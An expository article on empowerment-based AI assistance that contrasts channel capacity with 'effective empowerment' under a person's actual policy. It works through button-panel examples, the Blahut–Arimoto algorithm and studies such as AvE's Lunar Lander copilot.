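# Channel capacity versus the human's actual policy in empowerment-based assistance

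## Assistance without inferring goals, and how influence is measured in bits

Empowerment-based assistance is an approach to building AI assistants, whether robots or software, that aim to increase a person's influence over what happens. "Empowerment" here means a quantity from communication theory, measured in bits, that links a person's actions to the states of the world that follow them. The approach is an alternative to an older one, in which the assistant works out what the person wants and then helps them get it. Some researchers who favour empowerment measure the most influence the person could have, while others measure the influence the person has when acting as they normally do.

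### Guessing what a person wants

The usual mathematical model of the older approach is the assistance game. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. In one of their examples, the reward depends on how much the human prefers paperclips to staples. Each paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches, and this choice is the robot's only new evidence about θ. The robot then makes either 50 of each item or 90 of one kind. The even split earns 50 whatever θ is. Ninety paperclips earn 90θ, so they become the better choice once the robot's average estimate of θ passes 5/9.

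Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the inverse problem, assuming that the behaviour is optimal. One difficulty they found is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Another is that people do not behave optimally, so most later work relies on a softer assumption.

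That assumption is Boltzmann rationality, on which people choose better actions exponentially more often:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, and the coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one 73% of the time with β = 1 and about 95% of the time with β = 3. With β = 0, the person ignores value and picks each action half the time. An assistant can combine this formula with Bayes' rule to give more weight to rewards under which the observed actions were likely.

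Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls the formula the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning and describes where it fails. The formula makes the ratio between the probabilities of two actions independent of the other available actions. This gives wrong predictions when some actions are near-duplicates. If two doors are equally attractive and each has one button, the formula predicts an even split. Adding a second button for the second door raises that door's predicted share to two thirds, even though the doors themselves haven't changed.

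### When the guess is wrong

*AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"; Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) measured how much harm a bad guess about a person's goal does in a small simulated grid. A simulated person stood in the centre with a heavy block on each of the four sides. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see which square the person was trying to reach. When it had to choose between two candidate squares that included the right one, the person reached the goal in all 100 trials. The success rate fell to 55% when the two candidates did not include the right square, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. The failures all happened because the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and the trial ran until it timed out.

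An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment succeeded in every trial, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 with the assistant whose short list of goals included the right one.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a case in which the person cannot correct the robot. Human and robot take turns placing blocks, and the robot considers two target shapes. Two blocks are already stacked. The shape the person wants requires the next block at the side, while the rival shape allows it either at the side or on top. Placing the block at the side is only weak evidence for the wanted shape, because someone building the rival would also put it there half the time. A robot that starts out 30% confident in the wanted shape ends up at most 46% confident, even if it treats the person as perfectly rational, so it completes the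 rival. Placing the block on top would be evidence for the rival. Whenever the robot's initial confidence in the true goal is below one third, every move the person can make leads to the wrong structure.

These results count more against particular methods of inferring goals than against goal inference in general. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac improve goal inference by having their robot assume that people choose moves partly in order to be understood. In the class of tasks they study, one move is then enough to identify the goal. Goal inference can also work when there are many possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. Working with a simulated builder, it cut the number of blocks the builder had to place or break from 200 to 158 and built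 27% of the house itself. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help. But the assistant had practised on a collection of houses and trained with a model of how somebody with a given house in mind would act. Goal inference can work very well when both the collection and the model are about right. The concern is how the assistant would behave if they were wrong, and how it would detect the error.

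### Leaving the goal out

Empowerment-based assistance does not need a list of goals. Du and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that operates four doors, A to D. The person is heading for C, and a robot that tries to infer the destination opens B by mistake. A robot that increases the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It is in effect counting the different places the person can reach, so opening A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C, would add nothing.

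Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, want to avoid inferring goals because people may act badly by the standard of their own goals, may not know their goals, or may change them. They write that their method needs only one structural assumption, that the environment contains actions that a human takes. The assistant must also be able to observe those actions, which they list as a limitation. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, likewise want an assistant that forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but their assistant still needs a model of how a person would act for each goal the person might hold.

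Myers and colleagues acknowledge that some goals reduce a person's options. For example, a family that has a child can travel to far fewer places on holiday, but people wouldn't want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Influence is therefore at best a proxy for what people want, and how good a proxy it is depends on exactly what the assistant measures.

### Two agents in one environment

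The standard setting is a Markov decision process with two agents, a person and an assistant. In each state $s$, the person takes an action $a_H$ and the assistant takes an action $a_R$. The transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$ give the chance of each possible next state $s'$. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and actions, not on earlier ones.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The assistant follows a policy $\pi_R(a_R \mid s)$, which its designers choose or train. The person follows $\pi_H(a_H \mid s)$, the human's actual policy, which describes how they behave, including their mistakes and habits. In an assistance game, the human's policy also takes the goal as an input. Here it doesn't, so what the person wants is reflected only in how often they take each action in each state.

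For the person, the assistant is part of the environment. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, make this explicit by averaging over the assistant's actions:

$$p(s' \mid s, a_H) = \sum_{a_R} \pi_R(a_R \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a_H, a_R)$$

Suppose pressing a button opens a door unless the assistant has bolted it, and the assistant bolts it 20% of the time. A press then opens the door with probability 0.8. If the assistant stops bolting the door, the probability rises to 1, even though the person presses the button as before. An assistant can thus increase someone's influence by changing the effects of their actions. It may also be able to change the actions themselves by steering the person into different situations or habits.

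### Entropy, channels and mutual information

The units come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory. The basic quantity is entropy, which measures how uncertain an outcome is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. One of Shannon's examples is a source that emits the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. If we write A as 0, B as 10, C as 110 and D as 111, a long message takes 1.75 binary digits per letter on average, because more common letters have shorter codes.

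A channel connects an input to an output, and a simple one is fully described by a table of the probability of each output for each input. Shannon considers a line that carries 0s and 1s and flips one symbol in a hundred, so a 0 arrives as a 0 with probability 0.99 and as a 1 with probability 0.01. The averaged transition probabilities above also form such a table, with the person's action as the input and the state that follows as the output. The assistant's behaviour partly determines how noisy this channel is.

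Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action $A$ and a later state $S'$ it is

$$I(A; S') = H(S') - H(S' \mid A),$$

the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. On Shannon's line, with 0s and 1s equally common, the outcome has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing what went in leaves 0.081 bits of doubt, so the mutual information is 0.919 bits per symbol. It is tempting to say 0.99 instead, since 99% of the symbols arrive intact. Shannon's reply is to imagine a line so noisy that the output has nothing to do with the input. Half the symbols would still come out right by luck, but the mutual information would be zero, as it should be.

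Mutual information depends on both the channel and how often the sender uses each input. If the sender on Shannon's line transmits only 0s, the mutual information drops to zero even though the line hasn't changed, because the input is already known. Shannon notes that a teletype machine with 32 symbols can carry at most five bits per symbol, and that the actual rate depends on the source feeding the machine.

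Researchers have measured a person's influence in two ways. The original definition of empowerment is channel capacity, the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce. Myers and colleagues use what they call effective empowerment, the mutual information when the person follows their actual policy.

### A panel with four buttons

A small example shows how the two measures differ. A person presses one of four buttons on a panel, each of which opens a different door, and the assistant for now does nothing. There is one starting state, with all the doors shut, and each of the four human actions leads to its own next state with probability 1. The person's actual policy is to press the first button 90% of the time and each of the other three about 3.3% of the time.

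These frequencies could have at least two explanations. The person may always want the first door and sometimes slip. Boltzmann rationality would produce this pattern if the first door were worth 1 to them, the others 0, and β about 3.3. Or the person may never slip, and want one of the other doors one time in ten. An observer who sees only the presses cannot tell these two people apart, although the last three buttons are a nuisance to the first person and useful to the second.

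An assistant could score the person's influence by what the panel permits or by how this person actually uses it. If it scores what the panel permits, it makes no difference how rarely they press the last three buttons. One reason to score influence this way is that the person may need a button tomorrow that they have hardly ever used, and an assistant that lets that button stop working has taken something away from them. If the assistant scores actual use, the person's habits count. This also has merit, because a button that the person doesn't understand or can't reach adds to what the panel permits without giving them any more control.

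## Empowerment as the most influence a person could have

To score what the panel permits, an assistant needs a measure that ignores the person's habits. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) proposed one in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, though they meant it for animals and robots looking after themselves, not for assistants. They noticed that money, high rank among chimpanzees and mobility in the board game Othello all give their holder more options later. Empowerment measures this without specifying what the options are for.

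Suppose a person in state $s$ carries out a sequence of $n$ actions, $a^n = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$, and the world ends up in state $s_n$ with probability $p(s_n \mid s, a^n)$. The person's empowerment in $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s).$$

The maximum is over all probability distributions $p(a^n)$ over action sequences. Whoever does the calculation picks the distribution that makes the mutual information largest, without having to observe how the person acts. The result is the channel capacity, which doesn't depend on how often the person actually takes each action.

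In the original definition, $S_n$ is what the agent's sensors register at the end, which need not be the whole state of the world. *Empowerment*, a second paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, gives the example of turning a page with the left or the right hand. The two actions have the same result if only the visible page counts, but different results if the feeling in the hands counts too. What counts can make a large difference to empowerment. In the first paper, an agent on an open grid can step in four directions or stay put, and after five steps it can be in any of 61 cells, which gives it log<sub>2</sub> 61 ≈ 5.93 bits. Adding a box that the agent can push raises this to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the box's final position now counts too. If the agent can't perceive the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. The designers of an assistant also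 have to choose which differences in the world count as differences for the person.

### Counting outcomes

When every action has one outcome, the action determines the outcome, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the outcome. This entropy is largest when all reachable outcomes are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) conclude in *Empowerment*, a survey of the early work, that empowerment in such a world is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. The panel with four buttons and four doors therefore gives the person log<sub>2</sub> 4 = 2 bits of empowerment.

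If the third and fourth buttons instead open the same door, the person has only three possible outcomes, and their empowerment falls to log<sub>2</sub> 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Pressing all four buttons equally often would open the shared door half the time and give only 1.5 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, the person has to open each door a third of the time, but they can divide the presses for the shared door between its two buttons in any way.

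### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Counting outcomes does not work when the same action can lead to different results. The standard method is then the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972. For a single starting state it works as follows:

1. Give every action some probability, usually the same for each.
2. Work out how often each outcome would then occur: $q(s') = \sum_a p(a)\, p(s' \mid a)$.
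3. For each action, measure how much its outcomes differ from this average: $d(a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid a) \log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}$.
4. Multiply each action's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average of $d(a)$, which is the current estimate of the capacity, stops changing.

Each round shifts probability toward actions with distinctive outcomes and away from actions whose outcomes mostly duplicate those of others. An action that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, so the first step gives every action a positive probability.

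If each button on the rewired panel has probability 1/4, the first two doors each open a quarter of the time and the shared door opens half the time. The first two buttons score $d$ = 2 and the other two score 1. Multiplying the first two probabilities by 4 and the other two by 2, then rescaling, gives 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. All four buttons then score log<sub>2</sub> 3, so the algorithm has finished after one update.

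The algorithm takes longer with four separate doors if the fourth button is faulty, opening its own door only half the time and the third door otherwise. The capacity estimate starts at 1.66 bits, is just under 1.70 after one update and settles at 1.70. The final distribution gives the first two buttons a probability of about 31% each, the third 23% and the faulty one 15%. A reliable fourth button would add 0.42 bits to the three-door panel, while the faulty one adds less than 0.12. The starting point doesn't affect the answer. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026) identifies the algorithm's stopping point with the optimum of a convex problem, which has no worse local optima where the search could get stuck.

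The type of fault matters too. If the fourth button sometimes left all the doors shut, instead of opening the third, the capacity would still be 2 bits, because only the fourth button could produce that outcome and so the action could still be identified. Capacity measures how well outcomes can be told apart and traced back to actions, regardless of whether anybody would want those outcomes.

The computation grows quickly over longer horizons because the algorithm treats every sequence of moves as a separate action. With five possible moves, there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly ten million of ten. Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt (2015), in *Efficient Empowerment*, considered the sampling-based version for continuous states too computationally demanding to run on a working robot. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that there is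 no general method for continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel. Researchers often approximate the world by a linear channel with Gaussian noise and a limit on total effort. A procedure called water-filling then finds the capacity by putting more effort into the directions where actions have the clearest effects. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses this approach and essentially the same definition as in 2005.

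### A score for a state, not a forecast

The distribution that achieves the maximum serves only to score the state. On the original panel, it gives each button a probability of 25%, but this is not a prediction or recommendation that the person press the buttons equally often.

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) illustrates the difference with a cliff. An agent that maximises its own empowerment may like to stand where it could jump off, because jumping leads to states it could not otherwise reach. But it won't jump if it would end up broken at the bottom, with few options left. The empowerment calculation therefore gives the jump positive probability even though the agent won't take it. If the agent's footing is unreliable, it will also stay slightly back from the edge.

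An empowerment-maximising agent therefore involves two distributions over actions. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, explicitly separate the distribution used only to estimate empowerment from the policy that takes the agent to states where the estimate is high. Karl and colleagues describe empowerment as a single number for the quality of a state, which does not supply actions. To choose actions, the agent can predict the next state for each available action and take the one whose next state scores best, or it can use the score as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Some recent work couples scoring and acting more closely. The usual method for continuous control holds the average of the actions used for scoring at zero and optimises only their spread, whereas *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive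 Control* (2026) lets the average affect the capacity as well.

An assistant that maximises a person's empowerment scores states using a distribution over the person's actions, and chooses its own policy to maximise that score. The calculation doesn't use the person's actual policy. The assistant can therefore value a state without predicting what the person will do there, but the value may come from action sequences that the person would never find or carry out.

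### Plans that can and cannot react

The definition above is open-loop, meaning it assumes the person chooses all $n$ actions at the start and carries them out regardless of what they see. In closed-loop empowerment, later actions can depend on what the person has seen so far.

Empowerment can be much higher when a person can observe before acting than when they must commit in advance. Suppose two buttons open two doors, and a random switch sets the wiring to straight or crossed with equal probability. A lamp shows the setting before the person presses anything, and the only outcome that counts is which door opens. If the person has to commit to a button before seeing the lamp, either button opens each door half the time, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. Someone who can look at the lamp first can open whichever door they want, which gives them 1 bit of empowerment.

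Salge, Glackin and Polani report that Capdepuy (2010) showed in an example that feedback increases empowerment. Capdepuy also suggested calculating the closed-loop form with directed information, a form of mutual information for sequences that counts only the influence of actions on later states. At the time, Salge and colleagues expected the closed-loop and open-loop forms to differ little in most situations, and nearly all existing work used the simpler open-loop form. By 2017, Salge and Polani saw the open-loop form as a limitation when there is more than one agent, because agents who work together have to react to each other, and a person in the open-loop calculation can't wait to see which way the robot goes. According to Zhao and colleagues, Mohamed and Rezende (2015) estimate the open-loop form, while Gregor and colleagues (2017) and a later method by Karl's group handle the closed-loop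 form.

### The assistant inside the person's channel

The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ is part of what connects the person's actions to later states, so the person's empowerment depends on it:

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s; \pi_R) = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n; S_n \mid s, \pi_R)$$

The assistant tries to choose $\pi_R$ so that the person's empowerment is high in the states that follow. This nests one maximisation inside another. The inner one is over the ways the person could act in a situation, and the outer one is over the assistant's behaviour. The fourth button could be faulty because an assistant operates the doors and half the time mistakes that button for another. When the assistant stops making this mistake, the person's empowerment rises from 1.70 to 2 bits, even if the person never presses the fourth button.

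Salge and Polani developed this idea into a general proposal for robots, intended to replace Isaac Asimov's three laws. Those laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, but a robot can't apply a word like "harm" without understanding it. In place of the first law, the robot maximises the person's empowerment. In one of their simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't damage the robot. The robot isn't told about lasers or where the person wants to go. When the person is near the beam, the robot scores best by blocking the beam with its body, which casts a shadow that the person can walk through. It scores badly right beside the person because it is in the way. When it is far from the person, its position doesn't affect the score.

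A related quantity, proposed for obedience, is the channel capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. A robot can increase this capacity by reacting reliably to the person, whereas random behavior would add noise to the channel. When the simulated robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them, the person can steer it and could learn to use their own movements as commands.

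Salge and Polani acknowledge that the proposal has drawbacks. The robot needs information about who the person is, what actions they can take and what they can perceive. The designers must also set the number of steps $n$, and a robot with a short horizon will miss long-term effects. People accept laws, such as environmental rules, that limit what they can do today in order to prevent later damage, but such a robot would count those limits as a pure loss.

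### AvE: from simulated blocks to human pilots

The simulations in that proposal had no human participants. Du and colleagues, whose block-moving experiment with AvE appeared above, describe their method as the first to use the idea successfully with real people. They add the person's empowerment to whatever other reward the assistant has:

$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\, \mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

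Here $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets how much empowerment counts. In the block world, the assistant estimated the person's empowerment by simulating 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and blocks. It assumed the person could move to any free neighbouring square, and used no model of where they would go.

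Du and colleagues also tried starting the person in a corner, shut in by two blocks. Goal inference did better there than in the centre of the grid. It succeeded in 90% of trials when every square was a candidate goal, and in 92% when it had two candidates and neither was right. The empowerment assistant succeeded every time and took 5.24 steps on average, while goal inference took 4.35 with a short list of candidates that included the right goal.

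The study with people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. A software copilot saw the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs but not the flags, and it could override the player. The copilot always earned a reward for successful landings, and the study tested whether adding an empowerment bonus would help.

The first test used simulated pilots. Each was a damaged version of a good pilot that landed successfully 58.2% of the time on its own. The table gives the percentage of successful landings for each pilot with the best copilot of each kind.

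| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The bonus helped most with the pilot that often did the wrong thing. The landings in the first row are an odd measure of empowerment, since a pilot that never acts has no influence on the outcome and the copilot must have made them itself.

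Twenty people then each played 25 practice games, followed by 50 games with a copilot that had the bonus and 50 with one that did not. The order varied, and the players did not know how the two copilots differed. Both copilots had already trained on 500 games with the pilot that repeats itself, and they kept learning as the person played. The success rate was 33% with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). On the project's website, Du and colleagues describe the copilot with the bonus as slowing the craft down so that the player could control it. Without the bonus, the craft often came in too fast, and the copilot sometimes overrode the player and crashed.

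The players' own ratings are weaker evidence that they had gained control. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without it, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. They agreed significantly more that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. Some of their comments suggest that the craft was more stable but that they had less control over the side thrusters. When Du and colleagues set $c_{\text{emp}}$ too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, and never let the craft land. A plausible reason is that a craft can still go to many places while it is in the air, but not once it has landed. The study therefore supports adding a small bonus for something like empowerment to a task reward, but provides much less evidence about an assistant that maximises empowerment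 alone.

### A person who presses buttons at random

Calculating channel capacity would have been too slow for training during play, so the copilot used a proxy. At each state it simulated ten random action sequences and measured the variance of the craft's final positions. This is a continuous version of the 2014 sampling method, which counts the different final states reached by a sample of action sequences. Du and colleagues compared the proxy with known empowerment values for a pendulum and found that both peak with the pendulum upright. In the block world, replacing the direct estimate with the proxy lengthened the average route from 5.24 to 8.79 steps when the person started in a corner. The person failed to reach the goal in one trial in a hundred, which Du and colleagues put down to the assistant occasionally blocking the goal.

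The proxy differs from capacity in three ways. One is that variance depends on how far apart the outcomes are as well as how many there are. If a person can end up only at −1 or +1 on a line, choosing at random gives a variance of 1, and the capacity is 1 bit. If they can stop at any of eleven evenly spaced points from −1 to +1, the variance falls to 0.4, while the capacity rises to 3.46 bits.

Variance also includes movement that the person didn't cause. A gusty wind would scatter the final positions and raise the score while reducing the person's control. Du and colleagues therefore assume that noise is weak and the same everywhere, so that it adds roughly the same amount to every state's score. The conference reviewers who accepted the paper listed this assumption and the simplicity of the test environments among its limitations.

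Finally, the proxy assumes a person who acts at random, whereas capacity assumes the best possible choice of actions. This makes no difference on the four-button panel, where random pressing is the best distribution, but it matters over several steps. On the open grid, an agent can reach the cell five steps to the north only by going north every time. Random moves do that once in 3,125 attempts, so ten simulated sequences would include the cell about 0.3% of the time. Capacity gives that cell as much weight as any other. Whether a real person reaches it depends on whether they want to go north. The proxy therefore describes neither the most capable user nor the actual one, and it tends to undervalue anything that takes several deliberate steps in a row. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also objects that the approach is hard to scale to environments with many dimensions,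 and reports better results with its own method.

### Counting the states a person can reach

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) presents an assistant meant to learn from watching, without the simulator that AvE needs. The paper calls the agent being helped the leader, assumes that the leader is Boltzmann-rational, and defines three measures of the leader's choice. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might be in after $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the state after $n$ steps when the leader follows its own policy. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, which equals entropic choice over one step if every action leads to a different state.

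Discrete choice is close to channel capacity. A Boltzmann-rational leader gives every action some probability, so discrete choice counts every state the leader could reach, and in a world without noise the logarithm of that count is the leader's empowerment. Entropic choice differs because it gives little weight to states the leader rarely visits. It also counts noise, as AvE's proxy does. If a panel opened a random door whatever the leader pressed, entropic choice would be 2 bits even though the leader had no influence. Franzmeyer and colleagues remove one source of this error by conditioning on the assistant's actions, so that the assistant can't raise the score by behaving erratically.

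Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the measures in two small grid worlds where the leader had learned to fetch an apple. In one, the assistant had to stand on a switch to hold a door open. In the other, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the assistant only had to keep out of the way. An assistant that looked far enough ahead, and gave enough weight to the leader's later choice, succeeded in both. With a short horizon, it could block the corridor to keep the leader out of a place with few options, even though the leader wanted to go there. AvE opened the door only with a horizon of 3 steps and avoided blocking the corridor only with a horizon of 1, so none of the three horizons they tried worked in both worlds. They suspect that AvE's proxy mixes the assistant's influence with the leader's.

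In larger environments they used immediate choice, the measure that takes the least computation. In a foraging game where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, the assistant did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three assistants learned to shield the leader from its pursuers and did better than assistants trained on the leader's reward, perhaps because that reward changed only when the leader was caught. In both games they calculated immediate choice directly from the leader's policy, so these successes depended on knowing how the leader actually behaved, which is not used in calculating channel capacity.

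## Empowerment under the person's actual behaviour

Myers and colleagues include the person's behaviour in the measure itself. They score an assistant by effective empowerment, which adds up the mutual information between each action $a_t$ that the person takes and a later state $s^+$:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)\right]$$

The person's actual policy $\pi_H$ and the assistant's policy $\pi_R$ together determine which states $s_t$ occur, how often the person takes each action there, and what happens afterwards. The formula has no maximum over the person's actions, so only the assistant's policy can be optimised.

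The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to the person's later influence. It also sets how far ahead $s^+$ lies. After each step, there is a probability of 1 − γ that the state reached is chosen as $s^+$, so $s^+$ is ten steps away on average when γ = 0.9. Lasting effects therefore count for more when the horizon is long. Suppose someone presses the buttons of the four-door panel at random. If the first door they open stays open for good, that press carries 2 bits about every later state. If each new press shuts the previous door, a press carries only 0.02 bits with γ = 0.9, because nine times in ten $s^+$ shows the result of a later press. In the examples below, the person presses once and the door stays open, so the sum has a single term.

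Myers and colleagues give two reasons for the measure. First, an assistant can observe what people do and what follows, but it can't observe the more capable person assumed in a capacity calculation. Second, the measure concentrates on the futures people actually head for. They object that AvE does not necessarily help people achieve the goals they want, whereas their own objective helps a person reach "the desired states, not all states". If someone never enters the workshop next door, the tools in it add nothing to the measure, however much another person could make with them. This assumes that what people do is a fair guide to what they want, but the person may stay out of the workshop because nobody has shown them how to use the tools.

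*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between the two kinds of empowerment to Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis, which called the realised quantity "actualized empowerment".

### One panel, several people

On the panel, each button opens its own door, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of the person's presses. For the person who presses the first button 90% of the time, it is

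$$0.9 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.9} + 3 \times \tfrac{1}{30} \log_2 30 \approx 0.14 + 0.49 = 0.63 \text{ bits.}$$

Someone who always presses the first button has 0 bits, and someone who presses at random has 2.

None of them can exceed the panel's capacity of 2 bits, because each person's policy is one of the distributions that capacity maximises over. This bound is guaranteed only when effective empowerment and capacity are calculated for the same channel. For example, the two-button panel with random wiring and a lamp has an open-loop capacity of 0 bits. If a person first writes down which door they want, choosing each equally often, then looks at the lamp and presses the correct button, the note carries 1 bit about which door opens. Their effective empowerment of 1 bit exceeds the open-loop capacity because they react to the lamp, but it equals the closed-loop capacity.

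Some earlier work rejected mutual information under a fixed distribution. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 have the same result and one leads somewhere else. If the agent chooses uniformly, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits, although the two distinct outcomes give a capacity of 1 bit. This is a good objection to assuming a uniform distribution, but a weaker one to using a real person's distribution, since someone who understands the controls might use the exceptional action half the time and reach the full bit.

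The table shows how several faults in the panel affect capacity and the effective empowerment of the three people, in bits.

| Panel | Capacity | Presses first button 90% of the time | Always presses first button | Presses at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All buttons work | 2 | 0.63 | 0 | 2 |
| Fourth button opens third door half the time | 1.70 | 0.58 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Fourth button always opens third door | 1.58 | 0.56 | 0 | 1.50 |
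| First button always opens second door | 1.58 | 0.42 | 0 | 1.50 |

An assistant that repairs the half-faulty fourth button raises capacity by 0.30 bits, but raises the first person's effective empowerment by only 0.05 because they rarely use that button. Capacity is the same whether the first or the fourth button duplicates another, but effective empowerment falls further when the duplicate is the button the person uses most. In these cases, effective empowerment works as its designers intend, by directing the assistant to the controls that matter to this person.

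The person who always presses the first button knows which door they want and never presses the wrong button, and the panel works perfectly for them. Yet their effective empowerment is zero, because anyone who knows their policy already knows which door will open. It stays at zero if that button starts opening the wrong door, so an assistant that maximises this measure has no reason to prevent or repair the fault. Someone who presses at random, perhaps because they can't read the labels, gets the highest possible score.

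The problem also arises when behaviour is not perfectly regular. If a person presses the first button 99% of the time and divides the remaining presses equally among the others, their effective empowerment is 0.10 bits. Slips add to the score as much as deliberate choices do, so an expert who eliminates them loses influence by this measure.

Expertise doesn't always lower the score. An expert who wants each of the four doors a quarter of the time scores 2 bits if the state doesn't include which door they want today. If the state includes a calendar beside the panel that shows their plans, their presses become predictable again and the score returns to zero. Past behaviour can have the same effect in the theoretical part of Myers and colleagues' paper, which conditions on the whole history of states and actions. Once someone has taken a few steps towards a destination, that history may reveal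 the destination, and the remaining steps then add little to the score.

### An average, not a maximum

Myers and colleagues also explain their measure geometrically. Each action gives a probability distribution over later states, which one can picture as a point. The person's policy mixes these distributions into an average, which lies somewhere among the points. Remark 3.1 of the paper equates the mutual information with the distance from this average to the furthest point:

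$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) = \max_a D_{KL}\big(p(s^+ \mid s, a)\,\|\,p(s^+ \mid s)\big)$$

The "distance" $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same quantity as the score $d(a)$ in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. On this reading, empowering someone means enlarging the set of futures they could bring about.

The equation is false for most policies. Mutual information is the average of these divergences, weighted by how often the person takes each action:

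$$I(a; s^+ \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_H(a \mid s)\, D_{KL}\big(p(s^+ \mid s, a)\,\|\,p(s^+ \mid s)\big)$$

For the person who presses the first button 90% of the time, that button has a divergence of log<sub>2</sub>(1/0.9) ≈ 0.15 bits, and each of the others has log<sub>2</sub> 30 ≈ 4.9 bits. The weighted average, which is the mutual information, is 0.63 bits, while following the remark would give 4.9. As the habit strengthens to 99%, the mutual information falls to 0.10 bits and the largest divergence rises to 8.2. If the person never presses the other buttons, the mutual information is zero, but the divergence of an unused button is infinite because the door it opens has zero probability under the average distribution.

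The remark does hold for the distribution that achieves capacity. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021), one of the works behind the geometrical picture, studies agents that learn skills without reward. It shows that when the distribution over skills maximises mutual information, every skill in use lies equally far from the average and no other skill lies further away, so the average divergence is also the largest. On the panel this happens with random pressing, when all four buttons have a divergence of 2 bits. The same property is why the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can stop once all the actions in use have the same score.

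Ji and colleagues (three of the four also co-wrote the 2024 paper) state both facts correctly. They define effective empowerment using the average divergence, and prove that capacity is the largest divergence when the centre is placed to make that divergence as small as possible, which makes capacity the radius of the set of reachable futures.

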